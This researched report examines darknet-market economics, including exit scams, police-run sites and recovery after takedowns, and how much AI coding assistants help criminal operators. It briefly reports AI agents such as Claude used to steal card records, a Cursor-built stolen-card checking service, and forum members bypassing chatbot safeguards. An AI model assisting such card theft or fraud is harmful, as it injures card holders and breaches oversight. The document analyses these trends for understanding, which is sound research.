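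A rush of users from a closed rival can make stealing deposits more profitable for a market's operators than staying open, as may have happened at Abacus. The new users' deposits arrive at once, while the commission on their orders comes in slowly, and the weekly risk of closure may also rise.

### What the condition leaves out

The condition assumes that trade, escrow and risk stay constant, and that the operator values money next year as much as money today. It also ignores costs. If the invented market spends $10,000 a week on staff and servers, the future commission at a 2% risk falls from $2.5 million to $2 million after costs. That is no more than the amount in the wallet, so the reason to stay disappears. Even without these costs, two partners who split the commission but can each empty the wallet would each compare $1.25 million with $2 million.

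Other omissions make honesty look less attractive than it is. An operator who steals gives up a reputation that could have helped launch another market, though one who can easily reopen under a new name gives up less. Angry users may also pursue the thief. After Sheep's administrator took about $6 million in 2013, users worked together to trace the payments and published what they believed was the thief's real identity, according to *Online Black-Markets*.

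The threat of prison can push an operator either toward stealing or away from it. Stealing does not protect the operator from later arrest, but each extra week of running a site leaves more evidence.

Evolution is a rough test of the condition. The reviews that Cuevas and Christin used imply sales of about $44 million in 401 days, or $770,000 a week. Assuming a 5% commission, the operators earned about $38,000 a week and would have needed 17 years to make the $34 million they reportedly stole. Estimates from reviews are minimums, but even if true sales were ten times higher, the operators would have needed 88 weeks, longer than the average market lasts. By the condition, they should probably have left well before March 2015. They may have been waiting for the sum to grow, and users can't tell an operator who is waiting from an honest one.

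Operators can reduce the incentive for an exit scam by holding less money, through multisignature escrow, or by earning more from honest business, through fees. In the invented market, $10,000 a week in seller fees would raise the future income at a 3% risk from $1.67 million to $2 million, enough to make the operator indifferent between staying and leaving with the money. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (Campobasso, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) also argues that members' payments towards a site's upkeep can make an exit scam less attractive.

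Campobasso and colleagues also searched 23 forum markets for 836 aliases of indicted cybercriminals, reasoning that forums where such people traded must have worked. These forums were more likely than the others to verify their sellers, to have administrators who didn't trade there themselves, and to give the administrators a financial reason to keep the market going. The test depends on whom the police chose to pursue, and a forum with none of these aliases may still have worked well.

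### Could the police be running it?

A user who worries about theft can look for signs of honesty, such as prompt withdrawals and fair decisions in disputes. These signs don't help a user detect a market run by police, who don't want to steal deposits and have good reason to keep customers happy. Such a market could even be more reliable than its competitors.

Hansa had been a minor site for most of its two years, but about 5,000 users a day moved there after AlphaBay closed, Cuevas and Christin note. Police were running Hansa by then, and users could not have discovered this by checking the sellers' keys, because the sellers were genuine.

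An operator's own signature is no better a guarantee, and some users distrusted the second AlphaBay despite its valid key. Some administrators no longer try to reassure users about this. Moeller describes a forum whose administrators encouraged members to behave as if it were already compromised. Buyers who encrypt their postal address need to trust the site less, but it still has records of what they ordered and when, and it may hold their money.

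### What a new operator starts with

When a market closes, its best sellers keep most of their standing and lose their visible ratings for only a few months. A takedown that leaves those sellers free does little to reduce buyers' trust in them.

A new operator inherits the old site's trust only if users accept that the same person ran both sites and the old one closed honourably. Otherwise, the quickest way to gain trust is to attract known sellers, who bring their customers with them. But a seller's signature is evidence only about that seller, and an honest seller can work on a site whose operator is about to steal from everyone. This may be one reason why most users who kept trading after a closure moved to a single market that was already open, as ElBahrawy and colleagues found.

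Some sellers trade with little market structure. Ricaldi, Marjanov and colleagues, in *Uncovering the Trust Signals Supporting Telegram's Cybercrime Economy*, examined about 1.1 million messages from 167 Telegram communities that dealt in hacking services, stolen data and similar goods. They found fewer signs of trustworthiness than on forums, though sellers still posted proof of delivery and customers vouched for them. The study measured how often users would see such signals, not whether they believed them, so it doesn't show how much trust a market needs.

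An operator can build a record of paying people on time, but early payments are weak evidence of honesty. A new market holds only small sums, so even an operator who plans to steal later has more to gain from growth than from theft. Payments are stronger evidence once the site is large and the money in escrow is worth stealing. Abacus had run for about four years before its probable exit scam.

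## How much do illicit operators gain from AI coding assistants?

AI coding assistants can help operators write a market's shop software faster, but it is hard to establish how much time they would save. No published study has timed criminals building a site with and without AI, and an operator who saved months this way has little reason to announce it. The available evidence comes from posts on cybercrime forums, reports on attacks, a stolen-card service that left its server open, and studies of programmers with lawful jobs.

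### Sampling the forums

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They searched board names, thread titles and posts for 13 terms, including "Claude", "vibe coding" and "prompt". When a post matched, they kept the whole thread for context. This produced 808,526 threads. Removing those that began before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025. This total overstates how much forum members discussed AI, because broad terms such as "model" would also match threads about phones.

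The team could not read all of these threads closely, so they drew three samples. One had 300 random threads spread across forums and dates, another had 300 spread across topics that a clustering program identified, and the third had 2,603 that a language model, running on the team's own machines, had labelled as about vibe coding or its use in hacking. Two researchers read the combined sample and sorted it by theme. One of them also read more than 20,000 further discussions and spent about five hours on the forums themselves.

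A language model sorted each thread into one of five categories, including one for people who said that AI had helped them overcome a barrier (106 threads) and one for people who had changed how they worked (244 threads). Accurate counts would have been directly relevant to who gains from AI, but when the researchers read the threads, they found that the model's category was wrong almost every time. They did not use the counts, so their conclusions about skill rest on their own reading.

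The model was better at the simpler task of finding relevant threads. About 80% of those it selected concerned AI and vibe coding, which would be roughly 2,100 threads, or 2% of the total. The researchers don't estimate how many relevant threads it missed among the 95,292 it rejected. They also warn that the model's selection would have been misleading on its own, because it consisted mostly of long, detailed discussions of vibe coding. It left out some more common uses of AI that appeared in the random samples.

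### Who benefited before 2026

Until the end of 2025, AI coding tools mainly helped people who could already program. They used chatbots in place of web searches and reference sheets, mostly in their day jobs or on hobby projects. One forum member spent an hour trying ten scripts for downloading and sorting email, none of which did quite what he wanted, before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. People like him knew exactly what to ask for and could tell whether the code did it. Another member warned that users without a basic grasp of code would not know which part had broken and would struggle even to ask the chatbot to fix it.

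Beginners had less use for these tools because they could already get ready-made scripts, which are sold or shared for free on the forums. A tested script is more useful to a beginner than new code he can't check. Experienced members also mocked some beginners' efforts. When somebody posted a guide to disguising malware with a chatbot, another member replied that if this was the next generation of malware, a security analyst could finish the day's work in an hour.

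Forum members were excited about "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as having no safeguards. Hughes and colleagues found many requests for free access but hardly any accounts of useful results. After closing one well-known product, its apparent developers wrote that it was only an unrestricted chatbot and that anyone could get the same answers from a freely available model. Interest declined from early 2024, and members turned to bypassing the safeguards on mainstream chatbots, which took more and more effort.

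AI made more difference in schemes that depend on producing large amounts of text and images, such as spam blogs, social media bots and romance fraud, though users still had to do a lot of editing by hand. Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of using AI agents for the routine tasks of running a criminal service, such as setting up servers, managing a booter or converting the proceeds into cash.

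### Claude becomes ordinary

The researchers later extended their data to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads. If the later collection covered the same forums, about 11,000 threads a month matched the search terms in the last seven months, up from about 2,600 a month before. Mentions of Anthropic's model Claude rose sharply in early 2026. From January, forum members began using it for coding in large numbers, at about the same time as the lawful software industry. They mostly used it to write ordinary code for running illegal businesses, rather than programs specific to crime.

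This did not make most of them rich. Beginners complained that they could not get anything useful out of the tools. Complaints about technical debt, the repair work that builds up when people write code quickly and carelessly, became much more common. Many members announced that they had finished a project with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. In a thread that Hughes and colleagues call typical, members described doing low-paid manual work alongside fraud.

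The researchers describe the improvement from AI as a new baseline. A finished program is no longer much of an advantage if everyone can produce software faster. Forum members also reported falling prices for software services and less freelance work.

The evidence for 2026 is weaker than for the earlier period. The language model had selected 548 of the 575 threads the team read, so at most 27 (5%) came only from other sampling methods, compared with 600 of 3,203 (19%) in the main study. The researchers had found that the model tended to select long discussions of vibe coding, which people with problems may be more likely to start. Keyword counts separately support the wide adoption of Claude, but how often people succeeded with it is less certain.

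Some of the publicity for the study is now out of date. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* described the findings before the researchers added the 2026 data. By July, AI had made inroads on the forums, although it appeared to help only members who already had the skills to use it well.

### Vibercrime and the stand-alone complex

Hughes and colleagues compare what they saw with two scenarios, one a smaller change and the other a larger one. In the smaller one, which they call "vibercrime", criminals use AI for coding and basic automation but organise and earn money in much the same way as before. Skilled programmers get somewhat more done, although they have to spend part of the saved time checking code. One programmer might maintain software for several criminal groups. More beginners enter the business, and many of them sell poor products that are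 full of security flaws and run on code they don't understand.

The larger change is the "stand-alone complex", a name taken from the science fiction series *Ghost in the Shell*. AI agents would do so much of the work that somebody could buy a whole criminal business as a package and run it almost alone. The researchers call this a "crime-gang-in-a-box" and stress that it is hypothetical. They still expect people to do some of the work, because the tools would be unreliable and police and technology companies would keep disrupting them. More operators would also compete for the same servers and customers.

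For illicit online markets, vibercrime would mean more sites, many of them badly built, and experienced developers who could maintain several at once. In a stand-alone complex, one person could open and run a market, with agents handling the servers, complaints and payments. Hughes and colleagues did not study markets separately, so both descriptions extend their scenarios.

The researchers found elements of both scenarios, in more modest forms. The use of coding assistants as ordinary productivity tools fits vibercrime, the smaller scenario. That scenario also included AI lowering the skill barrier for beginners, but the researchers saw little sign of this. The closest thing to a stand-alone complex was the production of social media accounts and web pages, which was already highly automated before chatbots arrived.

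### Did coding limit success?

Hughes and colleagues argue that coding "was not a rate limiting step" for the growth of criminal businesses. Most operators can copy or buy the code they need, and they depend more on organisation, customers and a workable way to make money. The experience of the forum members who finished their software but earned nothing from it supports this argument.

The argument depends partly on what counts as coding. The same paper describes automating dull work, such as administration and customer management, as a key barrier to growth. This often requires writing scripts, which some booter operators didn't know how to do, so an assistant could remove a limit on growth even for an operator who already had a working site. By mid-2026, some forum members were starting to use agents for administrative and maintenance work.

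A more serious problem is that the study covers only forums that anyone can join, so it misses private groups and large operators. The people most likely to build the next big market may never post about their tools. One forum member, writing about schemes to make money with AI-generated influencers, said that the few who succeed avoid attention, while some of those who fail set themselves up as gurus.

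The researchers acknowledge that successful users may keep quiet, but argue that if the tools had brought large gains, forum members would have begun selling adapted versions, services or guides, as they had with earlier techniques. They found few signs of such a trade on the technical side of cybercrime. This argument is good for tools that need a lot of adaptation, but weaker for a product that anyone can subscribe to. When members asked for bots that could browse shopping sites like a person, others generally told them to use the AI companies' own agents, and no separate market for such bots developed. Similarly, an operator who gets good web code from an ordinary Claude subscription would have no reason to buy AI coding help on a forum.

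A lack of discussion is hard to interpret for another reason. Threads about using AI to write articles peaked early and then declined, which Hughes and colleagues think may show that the method worked and people no longer needed to discuss it. They take the near absence of threads about agents for running booters as evidence that few people were using them. Both readings may be right, because only article writing had an early burst of discussion. But a tool that works well from the start may never prompt such a burst.

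The data also end in July 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes fast progress among public models as of November. A beginner who could not get a working program out of an assistant in spring might succeed with a newer one. Better models would not necessarily help those who had finished their software but could not find customers.

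### Attacks that cost $25

Reports from companies and governments are more alarming than the forum evidence. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a cyber-espionage group had used its coding assistant. Hughes and colleagues note that the group used AI to coordinate widely available hacking tools at greater scale and did not invent new ones. They also cite a rebuttal that suggests a high failure rate. They argue that security vendors have an incentive to present small experiments as major developments and that vendors generally do not publish the underlying data.

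The attacks reported in autumn 2026 are harder to dismiss as experiments. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) relays findings by the security company Gambit about attacks run with Claude and two Chinese models, DeepSeek and GLM. Each scan of a target cost about $25. *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (SOCRadar, 2026) describes a server used by AI agents that had broken into three payment processors and taken 737,793 cards. SOCRadar, which sells threat monitoring, found the server because the attackers had left it exposed.

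The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has also seen more of these attacks, and published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) on 24 November. It had observed the rise since September, according to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers were using agent software that others had designed for authorised security testing, often with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people working without them, and learned from failures at once, but they were easy to detect, at least for now. The agency said that the weaknesses the attackers exploited were not new, that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker could not already get, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly every case.

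Hughes and colleagues would probably accept much of this description, since they also saw AI speeding up known methods. Their advice not to panic now holds up less well for attacks, because the increase the NCSC reported began two months after their data end. Neither the NCSC's account nor the companies' reports settle much about markets.

An attacker needs only one weakness in one victim, and the victim does not have to agree to anything. Suppose a scan costs $25 and one scan in 200 leads to a break-in. A thousand scans then cost $25,000 and produce five break-ins, and the 995 failures do not reduce the value of those five. If scans become ten times cheaper, the same money buys about ten times as many break-ins, until the attacker runs out of weak targets.

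A market operator can't rely on large numbers in this way, because every new site needs sellers to list goods and buyers to deposit money. Extra sites earn nothing if nobody uses them, and if some collapse with users' money, people may be more careful about the next. Attacks that take little effort could still affect markets indirectly. They add to the supply of stolen cards for sale, and attackers could use the same tools against the markets themselves.

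*Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), by Rapid7, which sells security software, covers a wider range of criminal work. It describes AI as a way to speed up routine tasks, including writing phishing messages, translating messages to victims, forging documents and debugging code. Rapid7 agrees with the forum researchers that most criminal chatbots are repackaged versions of existing models and that many are short-lived or fraudulent. Unlike them, it argues that AI lets less skilled people do more.

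The difference may come from the tasks. A beginner can see whether a translated message reads well, and if it fails, he loses one victim. Code for a payment system has to work thousands of times, and its worst faults may be invisible until somebody exploits them. AI may therefore have helped beginners commit fraud more than it has helped them run markets.

### Jerry's Store

In April 2026, researchers at the security news site Cybernews found Jerry's Store, a criminal service that depended heavily on AI-written code. It checked whether stolen payment cards still worked, so that criminals could resell or use them. It is closer to a supplier of markets than a market, although some reports call it a marketplace. *Carding service Jerry's Store leak exposes 345,000 stolen payment cards* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the Cybernews findings at length.

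The server was open to anyone who found its address and held about 345,000 card records with security codes, names and billing addresses. The service had marked nearly 200,000 of the cards as invalid and more than 145,000 as valid. Cybernews estimated that a valid card sells for $7 to $18, which would make the valid ones worth $1 million to $2.6 million. Paganini notes that the whole operation may have been worth more, since it reportedly handled other records as well.

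The operators had used Cursor, an AI code editor, to build the server and its administration pages. Their chat history with the tool was also exposed, so the researchers could trace the mistake. When an operator asked for a page of statistics about the service, Cursor made it available by opening a directory to the web without a password, which also exposed the rest of the directory's contents. According to Hackread's *Misconfigured Server Run by Hackers Leaks 345,000 Stolen Credit Cards*, the chat contained enough information for the model to recognise that it was helping to check stolen cards.

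The operators seem to have received the working statistics page they asked for. The flaw was in who else could open it, which they had not thought to specify and an experienced web developer would probably have asked about. Forum members had described the same difficulty in general terms, saying that users needed to know enough to spot mistakes.

Jerry's Store provides little evidence about how much AI speeds up the launch of a criminal service. Hackread dates its launch to late 2023, more than two years before the leak, and the published findings do not show when the operators began using Cursor or how much time it saved. The service may have saved weeks of programming and then lost far more through one error.

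The error is common in lawful software. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items built with popular AI and web-hosting tools. About 5,000 of them (1.3%) contained sensitive company data. Some of the tools made new apps public by default.

Criminal sites also leaked data before coding agents existed. Have I Been Pwned's *Carding Mafia (March 2021) Data Breach* describes the theft of nearly 300,000 members' email addresses from a forum for stolen cards. Researchers are also much more likely to find a badly configured server than a well-protected one, so an operator who used Cursor competently in April 2026 would not have appeared in the news. The Jerry's Store case is good evidence that AI can make a dangerous mistake its user fails to notice, but it doesn't show how often this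 happens or whether human programmers make fewer such mistakes.

### How much faster do programmers work?

Studies of lawful programmers give a better idea of how much time AI saves, although their results have changed quickly. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers. According to *IACDM* (2026), a paper on methods for AI-assisted development, they completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, using Cursor with Claude models of the time. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but they had actually been slower.

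METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a forum post, quotes the results of both trials. METR has since tested a different approach in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which compares people using newer and older models on the same task.

| Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
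| 16 experienced developers, early 2025 | With AI and without | 19% more time with AI (range: 2% to 39% more) |
| Developers from that group who returned, late 2025 | With AI and without | 18% less time with AI (38% less to 9% more) |
| New recruits, late 2025 | With AI and without | 4% less time with AI (15% less to 9% more) |
| Participants in the pilot published in November 2026 | Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, two Claude models | Fable 5 users took about 4.4 hours to match the others' result after eight |

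The early result is now mainly of historical interest, and the figures for late 2025 probably understate the benefit. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the people who expected to gain most were missing. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it could not reliably measure the time of developers who ran several agents at once.

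Participants in the 2026 pilot worked 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with the older model, which suggests the tools are improving quickly. But the task was to make a machine-learning program run faster, which is not much like building a website. The pilot also compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how long the same people would have needed without AI.

In the first METR trial, experienced developers believed they were working faster when they were working more slowly, so a forum member's enthusiasm or disappointment is a poor measure of time saved. Hughes and colleagues make the same point about their own sources.

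*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that coding assistants and agents both made programmers more productive, but that firms' output of finished software rose by less. The study examined 300 million work records from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. With agents, the delay came from code review, in which colleagues check changes before using them. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent more code back for correction.

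*Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, reports a similar pattern in data from Faros AI, which tracks software teams. Among 22,000 developers, individual gains persisted to May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had grown several times faster. AI tools may not have caused the whole increase, because teams that adopt them may differ in other ways from those that don't.

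None of these studies measured ordinary web development separately. An operator building a new market might save a larger share of coding time than METR's developers did in 2025. Those developers knew their established projects well, and their assistants had to handle a lot of existing code, which a market written from scratch does not have. Current models are also better than those in the early trials.

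There is some indirect evidence from the market for web developers. In late 2025, a freelancer on one of the forums complained that he could no longer find clients because so many people were building sites with AI and advertising themselves as professionals. Another member replied that there was still room for developers better than the average vibe coder. Falling prices would also help an operator who can't program, since he could hire a developer for less, although he would still have to find one he trusted.

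Illicit operators may also keep more of the time that AI saves than companies do, because a team of two has no review department. Empire's two founders, for example, could have put new code online as soon as it seemed to work. AI should save the most time on listings, messages and administration pages, and the least on payments, where a careful operator would still have to check the code or find someone who could.

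## Would cheaper development shorten recovery?

Suppose police seize a market's servers but miss its operators, who have no copy of the code. Building a new site takes them 8 weeks and winning back the old site's trade takes another 26, so recovery lasts 34 weeks. If an AI coding assistant made building ten times faster and users stayed as wary as before, the site would open after 0.8 weeks and recovery would take 26.8 weeks, which is 7.2 weeks (21%) shorter.

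The figures are invented, but the same limit applies to any figures. If building takes B weeks, regaining trade takes R weeks, and the assistant makes building s times faster, recovery takes B/s + R weeks, which can never be less than R. Building the software instantly would save 8 of the 34 weeks (24%), hardly more than the tenfold speedup. Doubling the building speed would save 4 weeks (12%).

This calculation assumes that operators start building trust only when the site opens. In practice, they can announce their return and sign up known sellers while the site is still being coded. If 6 of the 26 weeks of trust-building can happen before opening, recovery takes 28 weeks with slow coding and 26 with fast coding, a reduction of only 7%.

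The calculation also assumes that regaining trade takes 26 weeks no matter when the site opens, which may understate the value of speed. After past closures, the market that attracted most of the migrating users finished gaining share within about six days, slightly longer than 0.8 weeks. A site that opens while users are still choosing may pick up buyers who, by the ninth week, would already have settled on another market that suits them and be harder to win.

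The best recent evidence for this comes from BlackOps, a market that opened in July 2025, just after Archetyp, Abacus and a smaller rival, MGM Grand, had all closed. According to Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), it launched with 41,942 listings, more than twice as many as Archetyp, and had 63,979 by the end of November. But listings don't measure sales, and sellers can post the same goods on many sites. *Identifying key players in dark web marketplaces* (2023) found that the trade's resilience depends mostly on its network of buyers rather than sellers. The speed of the launch also doesn't prove that anyone wrote the site quickly. With that many listings at opening, BlackOps had probably recruited its sellers in advance, and its software may have been ready too.

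### Recoveries with almost nothing to save

Many operators don't need to write all of a market's code themselves. Utopia's operators, for example, reused the code of Black Market Reloaded. In the table, the time to regain trade stays at 26 weeks and only the starting point changes.

| Starting point | Weeks to build | Total recovery | Total with building ten times faster | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
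| No code | 8 | 34 weeks | 26.8 weeks | 21% |
| Copied code that takes a week to adapt | 1 | 27 weeks | 26.1 weeks | 3% |
| Replacement site finished before the takedown | 0 | 26 weeks | 26 weeks | None |
| No code, and a build as slow as Empire's | 26 | 52 weeks | 28.6 weeks | 45% |

Some operators prepare a replacement before a takedown. Huione bought its stake in Tudou five months before Telegram banned Huione's channels, and OMG had been online for nearly two years when Hydra closed. Most of the booters that returned after the seizures were back within hours or days, because their operators had lost little more than a web address.

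Operators as slow as Empire's founders have the most to gain from AI coding assistance. Their gain would be in opening a replacement site sooner, not in restoring total trade sooner, because total trade had already recovered months before Empire opened.

Development time often doesn't affect how quickly trade recovers, because buyers move to markets that already exist. ElBahrawy and colleagues found that users had at least two other markets to choose from after every closure but one. Even when Silk Road closed in 2013, five others were open, according to EMCDDA's *Darknet markets ecosystem* (2018), a timeline of more than 100 markets. New code could still help if the surviving sites can't handle the influx of users, as Black Market Reloaded couldn't.

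### Barriers, bottlenecks and saturation

Whether a cheaper input raises output depends on what was limiting output. *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) offers a framework for identifying those limits in cybercrime, which it treats as a form of entrepreneurship. The framework, developed through case studies of different cybercrimes, covers what conditions allow a criminal business to start, what barriers newcomers face, how the business can grow, which bottlenecks slow its growth, why defenders fail to stop it, and what finally limits its size.

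In this framework, writing the shop software is one of the barriers to entry for a market. Cheaper software lets more people open one. To grow, a market must then get past bottlenecks such as persuading strangers to deposit money and finding staff to settle disputes. The number of people willing to buy illegal goods online eventually limits growth.

Suppose ten markets open each year and two attract enough users to last. Cheaper code then raises the number of openings to thirty. If one market in five still succeeds, six will last each year. But if there are only enough experienced sellers and willing buyers to sustain two, the extra twenty markets will all fail. Forum members who finished a project with AI in 2026 but couldn't make money from it had overcome the development barrier but were still limited by the shortage of sellers and buyers.

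Past launches and police pressure suggest that software was not the main obstacle to opening a market in 2024. The EMCDDA's timeline shows that new markets proliferated after Silk Road closed, all built without AI. A decade later, ready-made scripts were available, but the number of launches fell by 42% between 2023 and 2024. TRM Labs says sustained police pressure has held back the markets' development and that full rebuilds of closed sites seem to be getting rarer. Europol also describes administrators as increasingly unwilling to take risks. This evidence doesn't cover the period after coding agents spread through the forums in early 2026.

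### What cheaper code could change

Cheaper code may matter more for who could open a market and how many could stay open at once than for the 7.2 weeks.

Cheaper development could matter partly because criminals can't raise venture capital and have to pay for new products out of their profits. On their research group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, Anderson's team compare this to running a technology startup with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". A cost that is minor for a lawful startup can therefore keep a criminal one from opening.

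Suppose a developer charges $5,000 a month for two months' work. At a 5% commission, the market must handle $200,000 in sales to earn back the $10,000. If the founder instead uses an assistant costing $200 a month for the same two months, $8,000 in sales is enough.

An operator who needs no developer also has one fewer person to trust. Hired workers can steal or talk to police, and paying them can leave a trail for investigators, as it did when Kingdom's administrators paid for graphic design. *Crime is boring* describes an industry that gives tedious maintenance to low-paid contractors, and an assistant could do some of that work too. Hughes and colleagues' vibercrime scenario includes a drastic fall in the number of staff needed to start and expand a criminal business.

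An AI coding assistant is not a perfect substitute for a hired programmer. A founder who can't read code can't check a payment system, and Jerry's Store is an example of what may go wrong. Hughes and colleagues also point out that police could use chatbots to monitor users. A founder who uses an assistant to avoid the risk of a programmer talking may leave a full record of the project with an AI company.

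Lower costs could matter most to markets that serve small language communities. If such a market trades $40,000 a month, earns $2,000 in commission and spends $1,200 on servers and moderators, the operator keeps $800. The markets on the EMCDDA's timeline lasted just over eight months on average. Over that time the operator would keep about $6,400, which is too little to repay a $10,000 developer but more than enough to cover an AI assistant. Over 16 months, the average for 2010 to 2023 in UNODC's *Drug supply: Dark Web*, the operator would keep $12,800, enough to repay even the developer.

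A community that can afford its own market may be able to afford a second, which would give its members somewhere to go after a takedown. But AI may also make separate markets less necessary. Hughes and colleagues suggest that better translation could internationalise criminal markets, which are still largely divided by language. A large market can also attract users from a particular country without building them a separate site. TRM Labs reports that Abacus attracted Australians by putting local references in its marketing and recruiting a moderator just for them.

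### Faster repair after a break-in

Assistants could also help markets survive hacking. The EMCDDA's timeline attributes around ten of its roughly 90 closures to hacking and lists a few more as either a hack or a scam. If AI let operators prevent or repair all ten hacks, and other closures continued at the same rate, markets would close about a ninth less often and their average life would rise from eight months to nine.

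Even that extra month is an overestimate, because it assumes that better programming could fix the damage from every break-in. An assistant might help a small team find the vulnerability and restore the site in a day instead of a week, but it can't refund stolen deposits or reverse the kind of slump that followed the theft at Silk Road 2.0. Faster repair would help most when attackers damage a site without taking its money. Attackers can also use the same tools to look for the next vulnerability.

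### What spare markets are worth

The strongest argument that cheaper development would shorten recovery is that it could increase the number of markets open before a takedown, which would likely leave more open afterward, even if nobody rebuilt the closed site.

Assume that each rival of the largest market has a one-half chance of surviving a police operation, and that one market's fate doesn't affect another's. With n rivals, at least one survives with probability

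1 − (1/2)^n

If each spare market has an independent 50% chance of surviving, a community with two has a 25% chance of losing both. If development costs had limited the community to two and cheaper code raised the number to five, the chance of losing all of them would fall to about 3%. The 50% rate is roughly in line with the booter seizures of December 2022, which hit about half of the services then running, though police chose the largest ones instead of picking at random.

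The formula overstates the benefit of extra sites because their closures are linked. Operation Onymous closed nine markets at once, according to the EMCDDA. Suppose there is a 20% chance that police find a weakness that all the markets share and close them all. Otherwise, each market independently has a 62.5% chance of surviving. Each still has a 50% chance of surviving overall, but the chance that at least one of five rivals survives is now only 79%, and adding more rivals cannot raise it above 80%. Markets that rent from the same host could fail together in this way, as could markets whose operators accepted the same faulty code from an assistant.

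Surviving sites are also of little use unless buyers and sellers will trade on them. If users trust only two of the five rivals, the chance that at least one trusted site survives is 75%, the same as if the other three didn't exist. Cheaper development can put a new site online in days, but that site has no record of paying people. The trusted rivals are also likely to be the larger ones, and TRM Labs says that police typically go after the largest markets. A survival rate of one half may therefore be too high for trusted sites and too low for unused ones.

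### When everyone moves to the same place

Spare markets offer the most protection when trade is spread across them. If ten markets have equal shares, closing one removes a tenth of the trade. But in the first week after a closure, about two thirds of the users who move go to the same market.

Repeated moves of this kind can undo the benefit of having many markets. Among Western markets that accepted Bitcoin, Abacus's share of sales grew from 10% in 2022 to 17% in 2023 and more than 70% in 2024, after one competitor closed voluntarily and police seized another. Smaller markets were open throughout, but that part of the trade still lost its dominant site when Abacus vanished in July 2025.

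Crowding also makes the favoured market less likely to last, because its operators may leave with the money before police arrive. Europol suspects that this happened at Abacus and MGM Grand, so the operation against Archetyp may have led to the closure of two more markets that police had not acted against. A calculation that assumes the surviving markets are safe after a takedown leaves out these later closures.

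New sites must also last to add to the number of spare markets. The number open is roughly the number that open each month multiplied by the average number of months they last. The EMCDDA counted 14 apparently active markets in mid-2017. If markets lasted eight months on average, it would take about 21 openings a year to maintain that number. If cheaper development doubled the openings but the new sites lasted half as long, there would still be 14 markets, and users would have to move twice as often.

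Markets seem to be getting shorter-lived. Europol reports that their average life fell again in 2025 and that they no longer have time to build a large user base. In the example at the start, the reopened site needed 26 weeks to regain its trade. A market with an average life of eight months, or about 35 weeks, would then have full trade for only nine weeks. Successful markets generally last longer than failures, so the average understates how long they survive. But as markets' lives get shorter, operators gain less by opening a few weeks earlier.

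### What would show that code had set the pace?

If writing code had been what limited recovery, most of the delay would have come before a site reopened, and waiting users would have returned trade to its old level within days. The booters reopened quickly but had still lost at least half of their visitors weeks later. BlackOps would fit this explanation better if payments or reviews showed that buyers had arrived as fast as the listings did.

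Researchers could also compare similar markets whose operators kept a copy of their code after a closure with those whose operators lost it. If those who kept it recovered sooner by about the time it takes to build a market, rebuilding the code was delaying the others. If both groups took about as long to regain their trade after reopening, and that took most of the recovery, trust was the larger obstacle. The comparison would need to separate arrested operators from those still free, because operators who lose their code often lose their team too.

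A third test would use the spread of coding assistants through the forums since January 2026. In the opening example, building takes 24% of the recovery time, so cutting building time by 10% shortens recovery by 2.4%. If building took nearly all of the recovery time, the same cut would shorten recovery by nearly 10%. The most informative closures would be in communities with few other markets, where migration can't hide the effect of a slow rebuild. Crimenetwork's closures in 2024 and 2026 could provide one such comparison if another German-language successor opens and researchers can track its monthly sales.

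To show that cheaper development had shortened recovery, researchers would need to see buyers paying on the new sites and total trade returning sooner than after similar closures before 2026. A rise in new markets or listings would not be enough, because a site can open and fill with listings without attracting buyers. Researchers would also have to rule out changes in policing. TRM Labs says that police increasingly close markets without announcing it, so that users assume an exit scam and carry on elsewhere. Trade could recover faster after such a closure because users did not know that the police were involved.

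## Could cheaper code weaken trust, or replace it?

AI coding tools could affect buyers' wariness as well as how quickly a site opens. More copies, scams and sites that leak information would give buyers more reasons to avoid a new market, while better payment software might let them use one without trusting its operator. In the hypothetical case where building takes 8 weeks and winning back trade takes 26, building ten times faster saves 7.2 weeks. That saving would disappear if buyers also took 28% longer to return.

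### Copies of real sites

Criminals copied darknet sites in large numbers long before AI coding assistants existed. Tor computes a site's address from its public key, producing a long string that few people can remember. In *Doppelgängers on the Dark Web*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2019) examined 21 million pages collected from 28,928 addresses between January and July 2017. They confirmed 901 addresses as phishing sites, which imitate a real site to steal from its visitors. Most of these copied five major services, including darknet markets. The Dream Market address with the most links from other sites belonged to an imitation.

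Many operators choose addresses that begin with a recognisable word. Yoon and colleagues warn that users then remember only the beginning, which an imitator can reproduce.

*A Comprehensive and Long-term Evaluation of Tor V3 Onion Services*, a later study by Wang, Luo and colleagues, found far more copies. They gathered 45,889 public Tor websites over more than two years and classed 487 as core sites and 35,331 (77%) as phishing sites imitating them. They grouped sites by structure and content, so they may have counted some sites' own spare addresses as copies. The two studies used different methods, so comparing them can't show how fast the problem grew.

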